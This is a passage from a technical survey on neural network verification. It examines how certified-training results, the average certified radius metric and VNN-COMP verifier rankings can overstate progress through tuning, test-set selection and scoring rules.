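More than one of these causes can contribute to the same increase, as happened with IBP training. Its published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 52.85% in 2021, and in 2025 Mao and colleagues reported 55.99% for the same training method. The 2021 figure came from quick bounds, whereas Mao's team used the stronger verifier MN-BaB. With IBP's quick bounds alone, their network has a certified accuracy of 54.22%. So about 1.4 points of the increase come from better tuning and implementation, and 1.8 points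 from the stronger verifier.

CROWN-IBP, a variant of IBP training with tighter bounds, also gained 3.1 points in certified accuracy, from 53.97% in 2020 to 57.11%. But its clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. The newer network is provably robust on more images but misclassifies more unperturbed ones, so certified accuracy alone doesn't show which network is better.

### Training losses that trade clean accuracy for proofs

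Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind the others. For robustness, the relevant loss is the largest one anywhere in the region around a training image. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers use two estimates. A PGD attack gives the adversarial loss, which may be too low because the attack can miss the worst input. Provable bounds give the verified loss, which is usually too high:

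$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$$

IBP computes the verified loss by passing boxes through the network. If a box with centre c and half-width r enters a layer that computes Wx + b, the smallest box around the possible outputs has centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the box's lower and upper limits separately. After the last layer, the box gives a lower bound on the correct label's margin over every other label, and the verified loss is the loss at those bounds.

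The main training methods use these quantities differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{IBP:} \quad & \kappa \, \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, \varepsilon)\\
\text{SABR:} \quad & \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x_{\text{adv}}, \tau\varepsilon)\\
\text{MTL-IBP:} \quad & \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, \varepsilon) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}
\end{aligned}$$

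IBP mixes the verified loss with the ordinary loss on the clean image. CROWN-IBP uses the same formula but computes tighter final bounds. SABR runs an attack, then computes bounds only for a small box of radius τε around the input the attack found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the verified and adversarial losses.

The weight α controls how much the verified loss contributes to the total loss. For example, suppose there are two labels and a margin of m gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)). If the attack finds a margin of 1 and IBP can only guarantee a margin of −4, the adversarial loss is 0.31 and the verified loss is 4.02. With α = 0.5, the verified loss makes up 93% of the total, so training mostly tightens the bounds. With α = 0.002, it makes up 2.5%, so training mostly improves resistance to the attack.

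Tight IBP bounds require strong constraints on the weights, which leave the network less freedom to fit the data. Mao and colleagues measured how close IBP's bounds come to the best possible ones in networks from several training methods. At small radii, the networks with the looser bounds had the higher certified accuracy, without exception. At large radii, there was no clear pattern. This helps explain why the best values of α and τ are tiny at 2/255 and much larger at 8/255, as these networks from Kaulen and colleagues show:

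| Method | Radius | Parameter | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | α = 0.001 | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | α = 0.002 | 79.10% | 64.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | α = 0.216 | 58.82% | 32.55% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | α = 0.488 | 51.87% | 35.74% |
| SABR | 2/255 | τ = 0.012 | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| SABR | 2/255 | τ = 0.029 | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| SABR | 8/255 | τ = 0.305 | 59.12% | 28.68% |
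| SABR | 8/255 | τ = 0.500 | 54.93% | 34.96% |

In each pair, the network with the larger parameter value has higher certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy. The networks also differ in other settings, so the parameter doesn't explain the whole difference. Another SABR network with τ = 0.012 reaches 81.96% clean accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is 1 point less clean accuracy and 4 points more certified accuracy than the one in the table. Among other changes, its training used a radius 1.55 times the test radius instead of 1.14 times.

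To isolate the effect of α, Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values between 0.000001 and 1 and kept the other settings as De Palma and others had published them. Under CROWN's quick bounds, the resulting trade-offs were about as good as those from a search over all the settings, though the full search did better in places at 2/255. A researcher with a well-tuned MTL-IBP setup can therefore choose almost any point on the trade-off by changing only α.

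### Tuning every method equally

Researchers usually tune a new method more than the older methods they compare it with, because they want good results and often copy the older methods' figures from earlier papers. CTBENCH, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, was the first attempt to tune all the main methods uniformly. The team retrained each method on the same architecture, searched systematically for good settings, and verified the results with the same verifier and time limit.

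They also found faults in earlier code for batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using the mean and variance of a batch of images. Some programs split a large batch into parts and used each part's statistics instead of the whole batch's. Others used one set of statistics for the attack and another for the clean loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Such faults are hard to notice from a paper because they appear only in the code.

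Retuning raised certified accuracy for almost every method and setting. It also reduced the lead of newer methods over IBP:

| Setting | IBP, earlier result | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, earlier result | MTL-IBP, retuned | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.38% | 98.37% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
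| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP had left 690 test images without a proof, 8.15% more than the 638 left by the best recent methods. After retuning, IBP left 620 and the best recent methods left 605, a difference of 2.48%, so most of the apparent progress there came from tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, most of MTL-IBP's lead remained after retuning.

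CTBENCH still reports one network per method and setting, and Kaulen and colleagues object that its tuning often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. At 2/255, for example, retuning raised SABR's certified accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4. If two researchers choose different trade-offs between the two, their methods may look different even when both could produce the same networks.

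### Comparing whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's whole Pareto front, the set of its best trade-offs. For each method and setting, they trained 300 networks in three runs of 100 trials. The first few trials of each run used random training settings. After that, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried training settings, and the program chose those likely to extend the front most. They used quick bounds instead of full verification during the search, then verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN. The search for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet, not counting the final verification.

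In nearly every case, a network from the new fronts had higher clean and certified accuracy than the earlier published one. The next table shows CTBENCH's results beside those of networks that Kaulen's team picked from their fronts for comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Setting | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
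| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
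| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

CROWN-IBP improved most at 2/255. Kaulen's team reports that the method's clean accuracy rose nearly 6 points over the best earlier results. One of their networks has 5.3 points more clean accuracy and 5.9 points more certified accuracy than the original 2020 network, though the 2020 result came from a different architecture and a weaker verifier. Another has the same certified accuracy as CTBENCH's network, 57.11%, and a clean accuracy of 77.69%, compared with 67.60% for CTBENCH's.

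Much of this gain seems to come from κ, the weight on the clean loss. Early work lowered κ gradually during training, but later papers, including CTBENCH, dropped it and trained on the verified loss alone, which is partly why CROWN-IBP had looked weak for years. In the network with 77.69% clean accuracy, κ started at 1 and was still 0.885 at the end of training.

Tuning also reversed the ranking of CROWN-IBP and SABR on TinyImageNet. In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is 1.2 points higher than SABR's. In the new results, SABR's certified accuracy is 5.2 points higher than CROWN-IBP's, and its clean accuracy is 11 points higher.

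### Where the gains are real

This family of methods has made little progress at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list is 35.74% for MTL-IBP, against 35.35% for IBP, which dates from 2018. They treat differences below half a percentage point as insignificant because retraining networks with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a point. IBP and CROWN-IBP even give the best trade-offs for users who want higher clean accuracy. SortNet, a different kind of network, does better, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

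At small radii, the newer methods are clearly better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy beats its IBP counterpart by 8.6 points in certified accuracy and 9.9 points in clean accuracy. Its lead over well-tuned CROWN-IBP is only 3.7 points in certified accuracy and 2.8 in clean accuracy, whereas the original publications suggested leads of 9.3 and 8.6 points. More than half of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP therefore disappears in this comparison.

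At these radii, SABR does better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP does better at high certified accuracy. This difference can be easy to miss in a table with one row per method.

These fronts aren't final either, because a wider search might find better networks. The search covered values of α and τ from 0.001 to 0.5, and several of the best networks use a value at one end of that range. On TinyImageNet, for instance, both of the MTL-IBP networks with published settings have α = 0.001.

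Chance also affects the results, because the search trained each network only once. When Kaulen's team retrained the networks from their CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds each, some networks' averages beat others' on both measures, so the averages no longer formed a front. Among the newest results, the student network from Melis and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, only 0.47 points above the best retuned MTL-IBP network, so its lead could also be due to chance.

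### Tuning on the test set

A test set is meant to measure how well a network does on images that played no part in its development. If researchers try many settings and keep the one with the best test result, they partly select for luck on those images. The usual remedy is to set aside some of the training images as a validation set, use it to choose the settings, and use the test set once at the end.

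Kaulen and colleagues say that tuning on the test set seems to be common in certified training, and name CTBENCH as an example. They call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. They also repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every front from validation tuning lay strictly below the corresponding front from test-set tuning, and at 8/255 this was almost always the case.

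They conclude that earlier results are substantially inflated, but they show the difference only as curves, without giving a number. The comparison may also exaggerate the inflation. If the networks in the validation experiment were trained on only the remaining 40,000 images, some of the gap comes from having less training data.

To estimate roughly how large the effect of selection could be, suppose that 300 networks are equally good and their test results differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of them would score almost 0.9 points above the average, and the best of 10 would score about 0.5 points above it. Real networks aren't equally good, which usually makes the effect smaller. Selection could still easily produce the small gains in the table above, such as MTL-IBP's 0.13 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but not CROWN-IBP's 10 points of clean accuracy.

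The more settings researchers try on the test set, the more their results improve by selection alone, so certified accuracy could rise gradually from year to year even if the methods did not improve.

### Average certified radius

A different problem in research on randomized smoothing is its reliance on the average certified radius (ACR). Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that changed the classifier or its training and claimed the best results so far. Eight reported ACR, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

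Their first objection is a proof that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Take a classifier that always returns the most common of K labels. It is right on at least 1/K of the images, and on those images all N noisy copies agree. The lower confidence bound on the probability is then α^(1/N), where α is now the permitted chance of error, so

$$\mathrm{ACR} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\alpha^{1/N}\bigr)$$

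As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit, but extremely slowly. With ten equally common labels and the usual 100,000 samples, the useless classifier has an ACR of only 0.38σ, and it would need about 10²⁴ samples to reach σ. Real classifiers on CIFAR-10 score well above 0.38σ, so the proof doesn't mean that published results are meaningless.

With two labels, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the right label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

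| Noisy copies per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it is wrong on half of the images. This matters in practice because large samples take a lot of computation, so users have good reason to choose a smaller number than the researchers did.

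### Easy images count for more

The second objection concerns how much each image contributes. If p is the probability that the classifier gives the right label on a noisy copy, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and a small increase in p changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dp} = \frac{\sigma}{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr)}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The rate is 2.5σ at p = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99 and over 1,000σ close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Below one half, an image contributes nothing, so small improvements on the hardest images have no effect at all.

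Training methods that score well on ACR tend to neglect hard images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues compared simple training on noisy images with CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method by ACR. CAT-RS raises ACR from 0.562 to 0.757 and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 4.8% to 20.6%. But it lowers certified accuracy at radius zero, where a prediction only has to be correct, from 68.7% to 62.3%.

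To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise ACR, they deleted such images from the training set. With σ = 1, they trained for 60 of 150 epochs and then removed every image with p below 0.4, which left 58% of the data. The ACR rose from 0.534 to 0.665. Certified accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8% at radius zero but rose from 23.8% to 28.7% at radius 1. With σ = 0.25, where they kept 91% of the images, certified accuracy rose at every radius they list except zero, where it barely changed. So a gain in ACR isn't always misleading, but with σ = 1 it partly meant giving up images that the simpler classifier got right.

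They then added two more changes: showing the easier images more often and searching for noise that fools the classifier. With all three changes, the ACR reached 0.844 at σ = 1, against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At the two smaller noise levels, the results were about equal. A method that deliberately ignores hard images can thus match or beat methods that took years to develop, at least on this measure. Sun's team accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they object that ACR doesn't show when a method neglects hard images. This neglect could be serious in a face-recognition system that never learns certain faces.

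### What to report instead

For a fixed number of samples, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the noise level separately for each radius and reporting the best certified accuracy there. When the number of samples varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. One classifier is then better than another only if it has a larger share of images above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, and often neither classifier does.

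The distribution also lets readers work out certified accuracy for a procedure that uses fewer samples, without running the classifier again. In one example with σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 from 100 samples with a 1% chance of error requires p to be at least 0.81. The classifier exceeds this on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the expected accuracy is 36.5%.

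A few months after the criticism of ACR appeared at a conference, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treated ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy.

### The largest safe radius for each image

Deterministic verifiers can also produce a radius for each image, though it takes many runs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) look for each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label. They then compare the distributions of these values instead of counting proofs at one radius.

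Which network looks better can depend on the radius. On 100 MNIST training images, excluding those that each network misclassified, one network was robust on 100% at a radius of 0.012 and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Certified-accuracy tables at these two radii would have ranked the networks in opposite orders.

To find the critical ε, Bosman and colleagues tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, using a form of binary search that runs two verification queries at once. If the program proves the larger radius safe or finds a counterexample at the smaller one, it can stop the other query, because the result holds for both radii. The search took about 12 queries and 12,750 seconds (three and a half hours) of processor time per image. At that rate, testing one small network on 10,000 images would take about four years of processor time.

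A sample may be enough. For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, which has only two parameters to estimate. But with about 100 images per network, the test could easily miss moderate departures, and many of the adversarially trained networks didn't fit this distribution.

For larger networks, the method often fails. On one adversarially trained convolutional CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN returned no answer at any radius for 47% of the images, with a limit of one hour per query. For the other images, the average gap between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample was 0.046, or about 12/255. This gap is wider than both standard radii for CIFAR-10, so the distribution gives little information about robustness at either.

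Certified training might make such distributions practical to compute. For one MNIST architecture, the average gap was 0.037 after adversarial training with PGD and 0.006 after training with DiffAI, an early method that, like IBP, trains on bounds from boxes. A single architecture is thin evidence, but the smaller gap is what one would expect if certified training makes networks easier to verify at many radii.

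The distributions also leave out the images that a network misclassifies, so a network can look more robust because it misclassifies the difficult images. Assigning those images a critical ε of zero would fix this. The share of images with a critical ε of at least r would then be the certified accuracy at r, for every radius in the search.

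## Does a higher solved count mean that verifiers have improved?

A verifier's solved count can rise because the verifier improved, because the instances were easier, or because its developers tuned it to those instances. Its VNN-COMP score can change even when its answers stay the same, since the score depends on which other tools compete.

### How many instances are easy?

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026 and solved 93.8% of the regular-track instances. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find out how many a very simple tool can solve, which helps show how impressive that figure is. If a PGD attack and CROWN's bounds leave an instance undecided, SuperSimple runs α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the bounds. It stops there even if the instance is still undecided.

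SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%. Its results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 823 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 177 |
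| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 160 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 8 | 66 |

More than half of SuperSimple's solved instances come from safeNLP. Without that benchmark, its solved share falls from 46% to 32%, while α,β-CROWN's falls only from 93.8% to 90.9%. The figures for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are low partly because the α,β-CROWN team deliberately removed images that CROWN could already prove.

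On malware classification, SuperSimple missed one instance and solved one more than Vibecheck, the overall runner-up. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen suggests that if SuperSimple can solve almost all of a benchmark, the benchmark is largely solved and of limited use for measuring further progress.

The best tools also solve every instance in many benchmarks where SuperSimple does poorly. At least two tools solved every instance in 10 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and nine tools did in LinearizeNN. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both did so in all ten. These ten benchmarks contain 1,804 instances, more than half of the track. Solved counts on them can't show which of the two tools is better, and neither tool can raise its count on them next year.

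α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved in the whole track. Of these, 190 are in five image benchmarks: 77 in vision transformers, 40 in CIFAR-100, 28 in CORA, 23 in TinyImageNet and 22 in Kaulen's certified-training benchmark. Solving half of the 209 could be a major advance, but it would raise the solved share by only about 3 points.

### Making old instances harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen argue that many existing instances are too easy or too hard to be useful. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The correct answer stays the same because neither the function nor the property changes.

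ReluSplitter takes stable ReLUs, which are always active or always inactive for the inputs in question, and makes them unstable. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that a verifier doesn't need to branch on stable ReLUs, which speeds up verification significantly.

A small construction illustrates how this can work. Suppose that a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 5, so the ReLU is always active and its output is simply z. Now replace it with

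$$p = \max(z-3,\,0), \qquad q = \max(3-z,\,0), \qquad \text{output} = \max(p-q+3,\,0)$$

The output is the same as before for every z. At z = 5, for example, p is 2 and q is 0, which gives 5. But z − 3 can be positive or negative, so p and q are both unstable. If a verifier encloses each of them between straight lines, then at z = 3 it must allow both to take any value from 0 to 1, so it can only conclude that the output is between 2 and 4, when the true value is 3. Splitting on the sign of z − 3 removes the error, but n such neurons can create up to 2ⁿ extra cases.

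The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has 120 instances drawn from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Some use the original networks and others use rewritten versions, which get three times the time limit. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. Rewriting a network does little to hinder an attack, because an attack works by running the network and rewriting doesn't change the outputs.

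α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, and PyRAT solved 94. The benchmark therefore separates the two leaders from the other three tools, but not from each other. Its difficulty is also artificial. Developers could make a tool detect and undo the rewriting, which would raise its solved count without helping on ordinary networks.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

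A solved count also doesn't show whether two tools solve the same instances. König and colleagues studied this with eight complete verifiers, five for CPUs and three for GPUs. They collected 41 networks for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10 from earlier work, tested 100 images per network, and allowed an hour per instance. Their main results are for a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255.

They measure a tool's contribution to a group in two ways. Let V be the set of all n tools, and let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of tool v is the number of instances the group would lose without it. The Shapley value is the average number of instances v adds when the tools join the group one at a time, taken over all possible orders π:

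$$\mathrm{MC}_v = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}), \qquad \phi_v = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(s(V^{\pi}_v) - s(V^{\pi}_v \setminus \{v\})\bigr)$$

Here V^π_v contains v and the tools that join before it in order π.

In an invented example, three tools attempt the same ten instances. A solves instances 1 to 8, B solves 1 to 7, and C solves 1, 9 and 10. Removing A would leave instance 8 unsolved, removing B would leave none unsolved, and removing C would leave 9 and 10 unsolved.

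B's Shapley value is the average number of instances it adds across the six orders. B adds 7 instances in the two orders where it joins first, and 6 in the order C, B, A, because C has already solved instance 1. It adds none in the other three orders, where A joins before B. The average is (7 + 7 + 6)/6 = 3.33.

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 4.33 |
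| B | 7 | 0 | 3.33 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |

A quicker way to get the same Shapley values is to give each instance one point and split it equally among the tools that solve it. The values therefore add up to 10, the number of instances the group solves. C has the highest marginal contribution although it solves the fewest instances. B's marginal contribution is zero, but only because A solves every instance that B does.

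### Do the tools complement each other?

König and colleagues conclude that the tools strongly complement each other and that none is best on every instance. The table gives their results for the three GPU tools on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances for each data set. The last two columns show each tool's share of the total marginal contribution and of the total Shapley value.

| Data set | Tool | Solved | Share of marginal contribution | Share of Shapley value |
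|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| | MN-BaB | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| | BaDNB | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-CROWN | 1,828 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| | MN-BaB | 1,639 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| | BaDNB | 2,332 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

BaDNB ranks last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10, so a ranking from one data set does not hold on the other. On MNIST, β-CROWN solves the most instances, but at least one of the other two verifiers also solves almost all of them.

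But these shares can exaggerate how much a second tool helps. On MNIST, the three tools together solve 2,308 instances, only 61 more than β-CROWN alone, so MN-BaB's 0.69 is a large share of a small number. On CIFAR-10, the group solves just 32 more than BaDNB alone.

The gains are somewhat larger for the CPU tools. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved 915 instances and VeriNet 841. Running each for half an hour would solve 963, about 5% more than Neurify solves in a full hour. On MNIST, combining VeriNet and nnenum in the same way would solve only 1% more than VeriNet alone. For both kinds of hardware and both data sets, the best single tool solves 94% to 99% of the instances its whole group solves, so choosing the right tool for a data set matters more here than combining several.

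Some of the differences also come from software compatibility rather than the algorithms. BaDNB's low count on MNIST is largely due to unsupported network structures and unexplained errors. Most of the MNIST instances that Neurify missed involve images stored with three dimensions, while Neurify accepts only two or four. These limits affect users who can't change the software, but fixing them would raise the solved count without improving the verification methods.

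The ranking of verifiers also depends on the perturbation radius. On MNIST, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, does much worse than most other CPU tools at small radii but matches or beats them at large radii, where it also solves many instances that they miss.

König and colleagues applied the same analysis to the VNN-COMP 2022 results and got a different result for GPU tools, with β-CROWN dominating the others almost completely. They think this is most likely because the competition tested local robustness on only 17 networks. Tuning may also have contributed, since the competing teams could adapt their tools to the benchmarks, whereas König and colleagues used default settings. A single tool led again in 2026, when α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, alone or tied, on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

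### A third tool can change the gap between two others

VNN-COMP scores depend on who enters, because they are relative to the best tool on each benchmark. On the vision transformers, the scores would have been quite different without ACT:

| Tool | Solved | Actual score | Score without ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
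| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |

α,β-CROWN solved 12 more instances than Vibecheck in either case. Those 12 instances are worth 6.0 points with ACT in the competition and 9.8 without it. The gap between the two tools in the overall ranking would grow from 65.4 to 69.2 points. No places would change in 2026, but they could in a closer contest.

Suppose two benchmarks have 100 instances each. Tool A solves 50 on the first and 85 on the second, and tool B solves 40 and 100. If only A and B compete, A gets 100 + 85 = 185 points and B gets 80 + 100 = 180. If a third tool enters and solves all 100 instances on the first benchmark, A drops to 50 + 85 = 135 and B to 40 + 100 = 140, so B overtakes A although neither tool has changed.

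Incorrect proofs can also lower every other tool's score. If some of ACT's 200 proofs were wrong, they would still do so until another tool produced a counterexample.

A tool's solved count, unlike its score, doesn't depend on which other tools compete, so it is a better basis for comparing years. α,β-CROWN would have solved 123 instances whoever else competed. Marginal contributions, however, depend heavily on the other tools. In the earlier example with ten instances, B's marginal contribution would rise from 0 to 6 if A dropped out.

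### Tuning for the competition

VNN-COMP teams see the benchmarks before they submit their tools, and some adapt their settings to each one. NNV's developers write that they tailor their approach to the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately from the main version and recommends the entry only for reproducing the competition's results. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say their tool runs on the benchmarks without tuning.

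There is a good case for letting developers choose the settings for their own verifiers. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, according to König and colleagues, and a poor choice can make a good algorithm look weak. Results with the developers' settings show what a tool can do when experts configure it, which would help a researcher decide which method to build on.

But most users aren't experts on the tool. An engineer with one network to verify will probably run it with default settings, and may lack the time and knowledge to tune it. This is why König and colleagues used default settings for all eight verifiers. They regard testing with either tuned or default settings as valid, which seems right as long as readers know which one a result reflects.

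Tuning is a bigger problem for measuring progress. A team that finds better settings for a familiar benchmark will solve more instances on it, even if its algorithm is the same as last year's. Different settings are also the most likely reason α,β-CROWN found two more counterexamples on Kaulen's certified-training benchmark.

Because instances are chosen at random, teams can't tune their verifiers for each image, though settings that suit a benchmark's networks will usually carry over to new images. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

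### A verifier written with a coding agent

Coding agents could make this kind of adaptation much less work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, to build Vibecheck. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN and had no penalties. They are also on the team behind nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh and solved less than half as many.

Vibecheck shows that two experts with a coding agent can now build a verifier that comes close to the best one in a couple of months. This is progress in how fast people can build these tools, and Vibecheck's users benefit whether or not its ideas are new. It is weaker evidence that verification methods have improved, because Vibecheck mostly combines existing techniques, including bound propagation, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and integer programming. Its developers describe only one component,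 a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, as "maybe new".

The scores show no sign that the agent simply fit the tool to well-known benchmarks. Vibecheck averaged 96.7 points on the four regular benchmarks with 2026 in their names and 94.6 on the other 20. But this is a weak test, because some of the four are updates of older benchmarks and the teams could see all four before the deadline. A stronger test would be to run Vibecheck with default settings on networks its developers had never seen, much as König and colleagues did with other tools.

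### Comparing results over several years

If verifiers improve, they should do better on benchmarks that stay the same. A tool's place in the ranking is a poor substitute for this comparison. The places for 2024 come from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and those for 2025 from the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues:

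| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |

nnenum fell from fourth to eleventh even though its developers kept extending it. NeuralSAT may have dropped from second to fourth without changing at all, since the reports for 2025 and 2026 give the same version identifier for it. The identifier could be out of date, however. The 2024 and 2025 reports also share one for CORA, although its developers describe a different method in each.

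Total solved counts aren't comparable between years, because the regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Even a benchmark that stays in the competition may contain new instances, drawn with a different random seed. In 2026, the organisers also tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

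ACAS Xu results can be compared over a longer period because the networks and properties have not changed since 2017. On the property about a distant and much slower aircraft, Reluplex averaged about 9,600 seconds for each of its 41 proofs and timed out on four networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 45 instances. If the results list the properties in order, PyRAT needed less than 3 seconds for each instance.

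Better hardware explains some of this difference, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU. But nnenum, on a machine without one, averaged about 11 seconds on the same 45 instances. Even if it kept all 64 virtual CPUs busy, it used only about 700 processor-seconds per proof, less than a tenth of Reluplex's average. Processors have become faster since 2017, but probably not by that much, so better algorithms and software likely explain most of the remaining difference.

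The same benchmark can't show much further progress by the leading tools, because three of them already solve every instance. Even a large speedup may no longer change the count. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique could cut the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controller is stable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances of a benchmark on this problem, so halving the time again would not raise its solved count.

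## Could the reported proofs be wrong?

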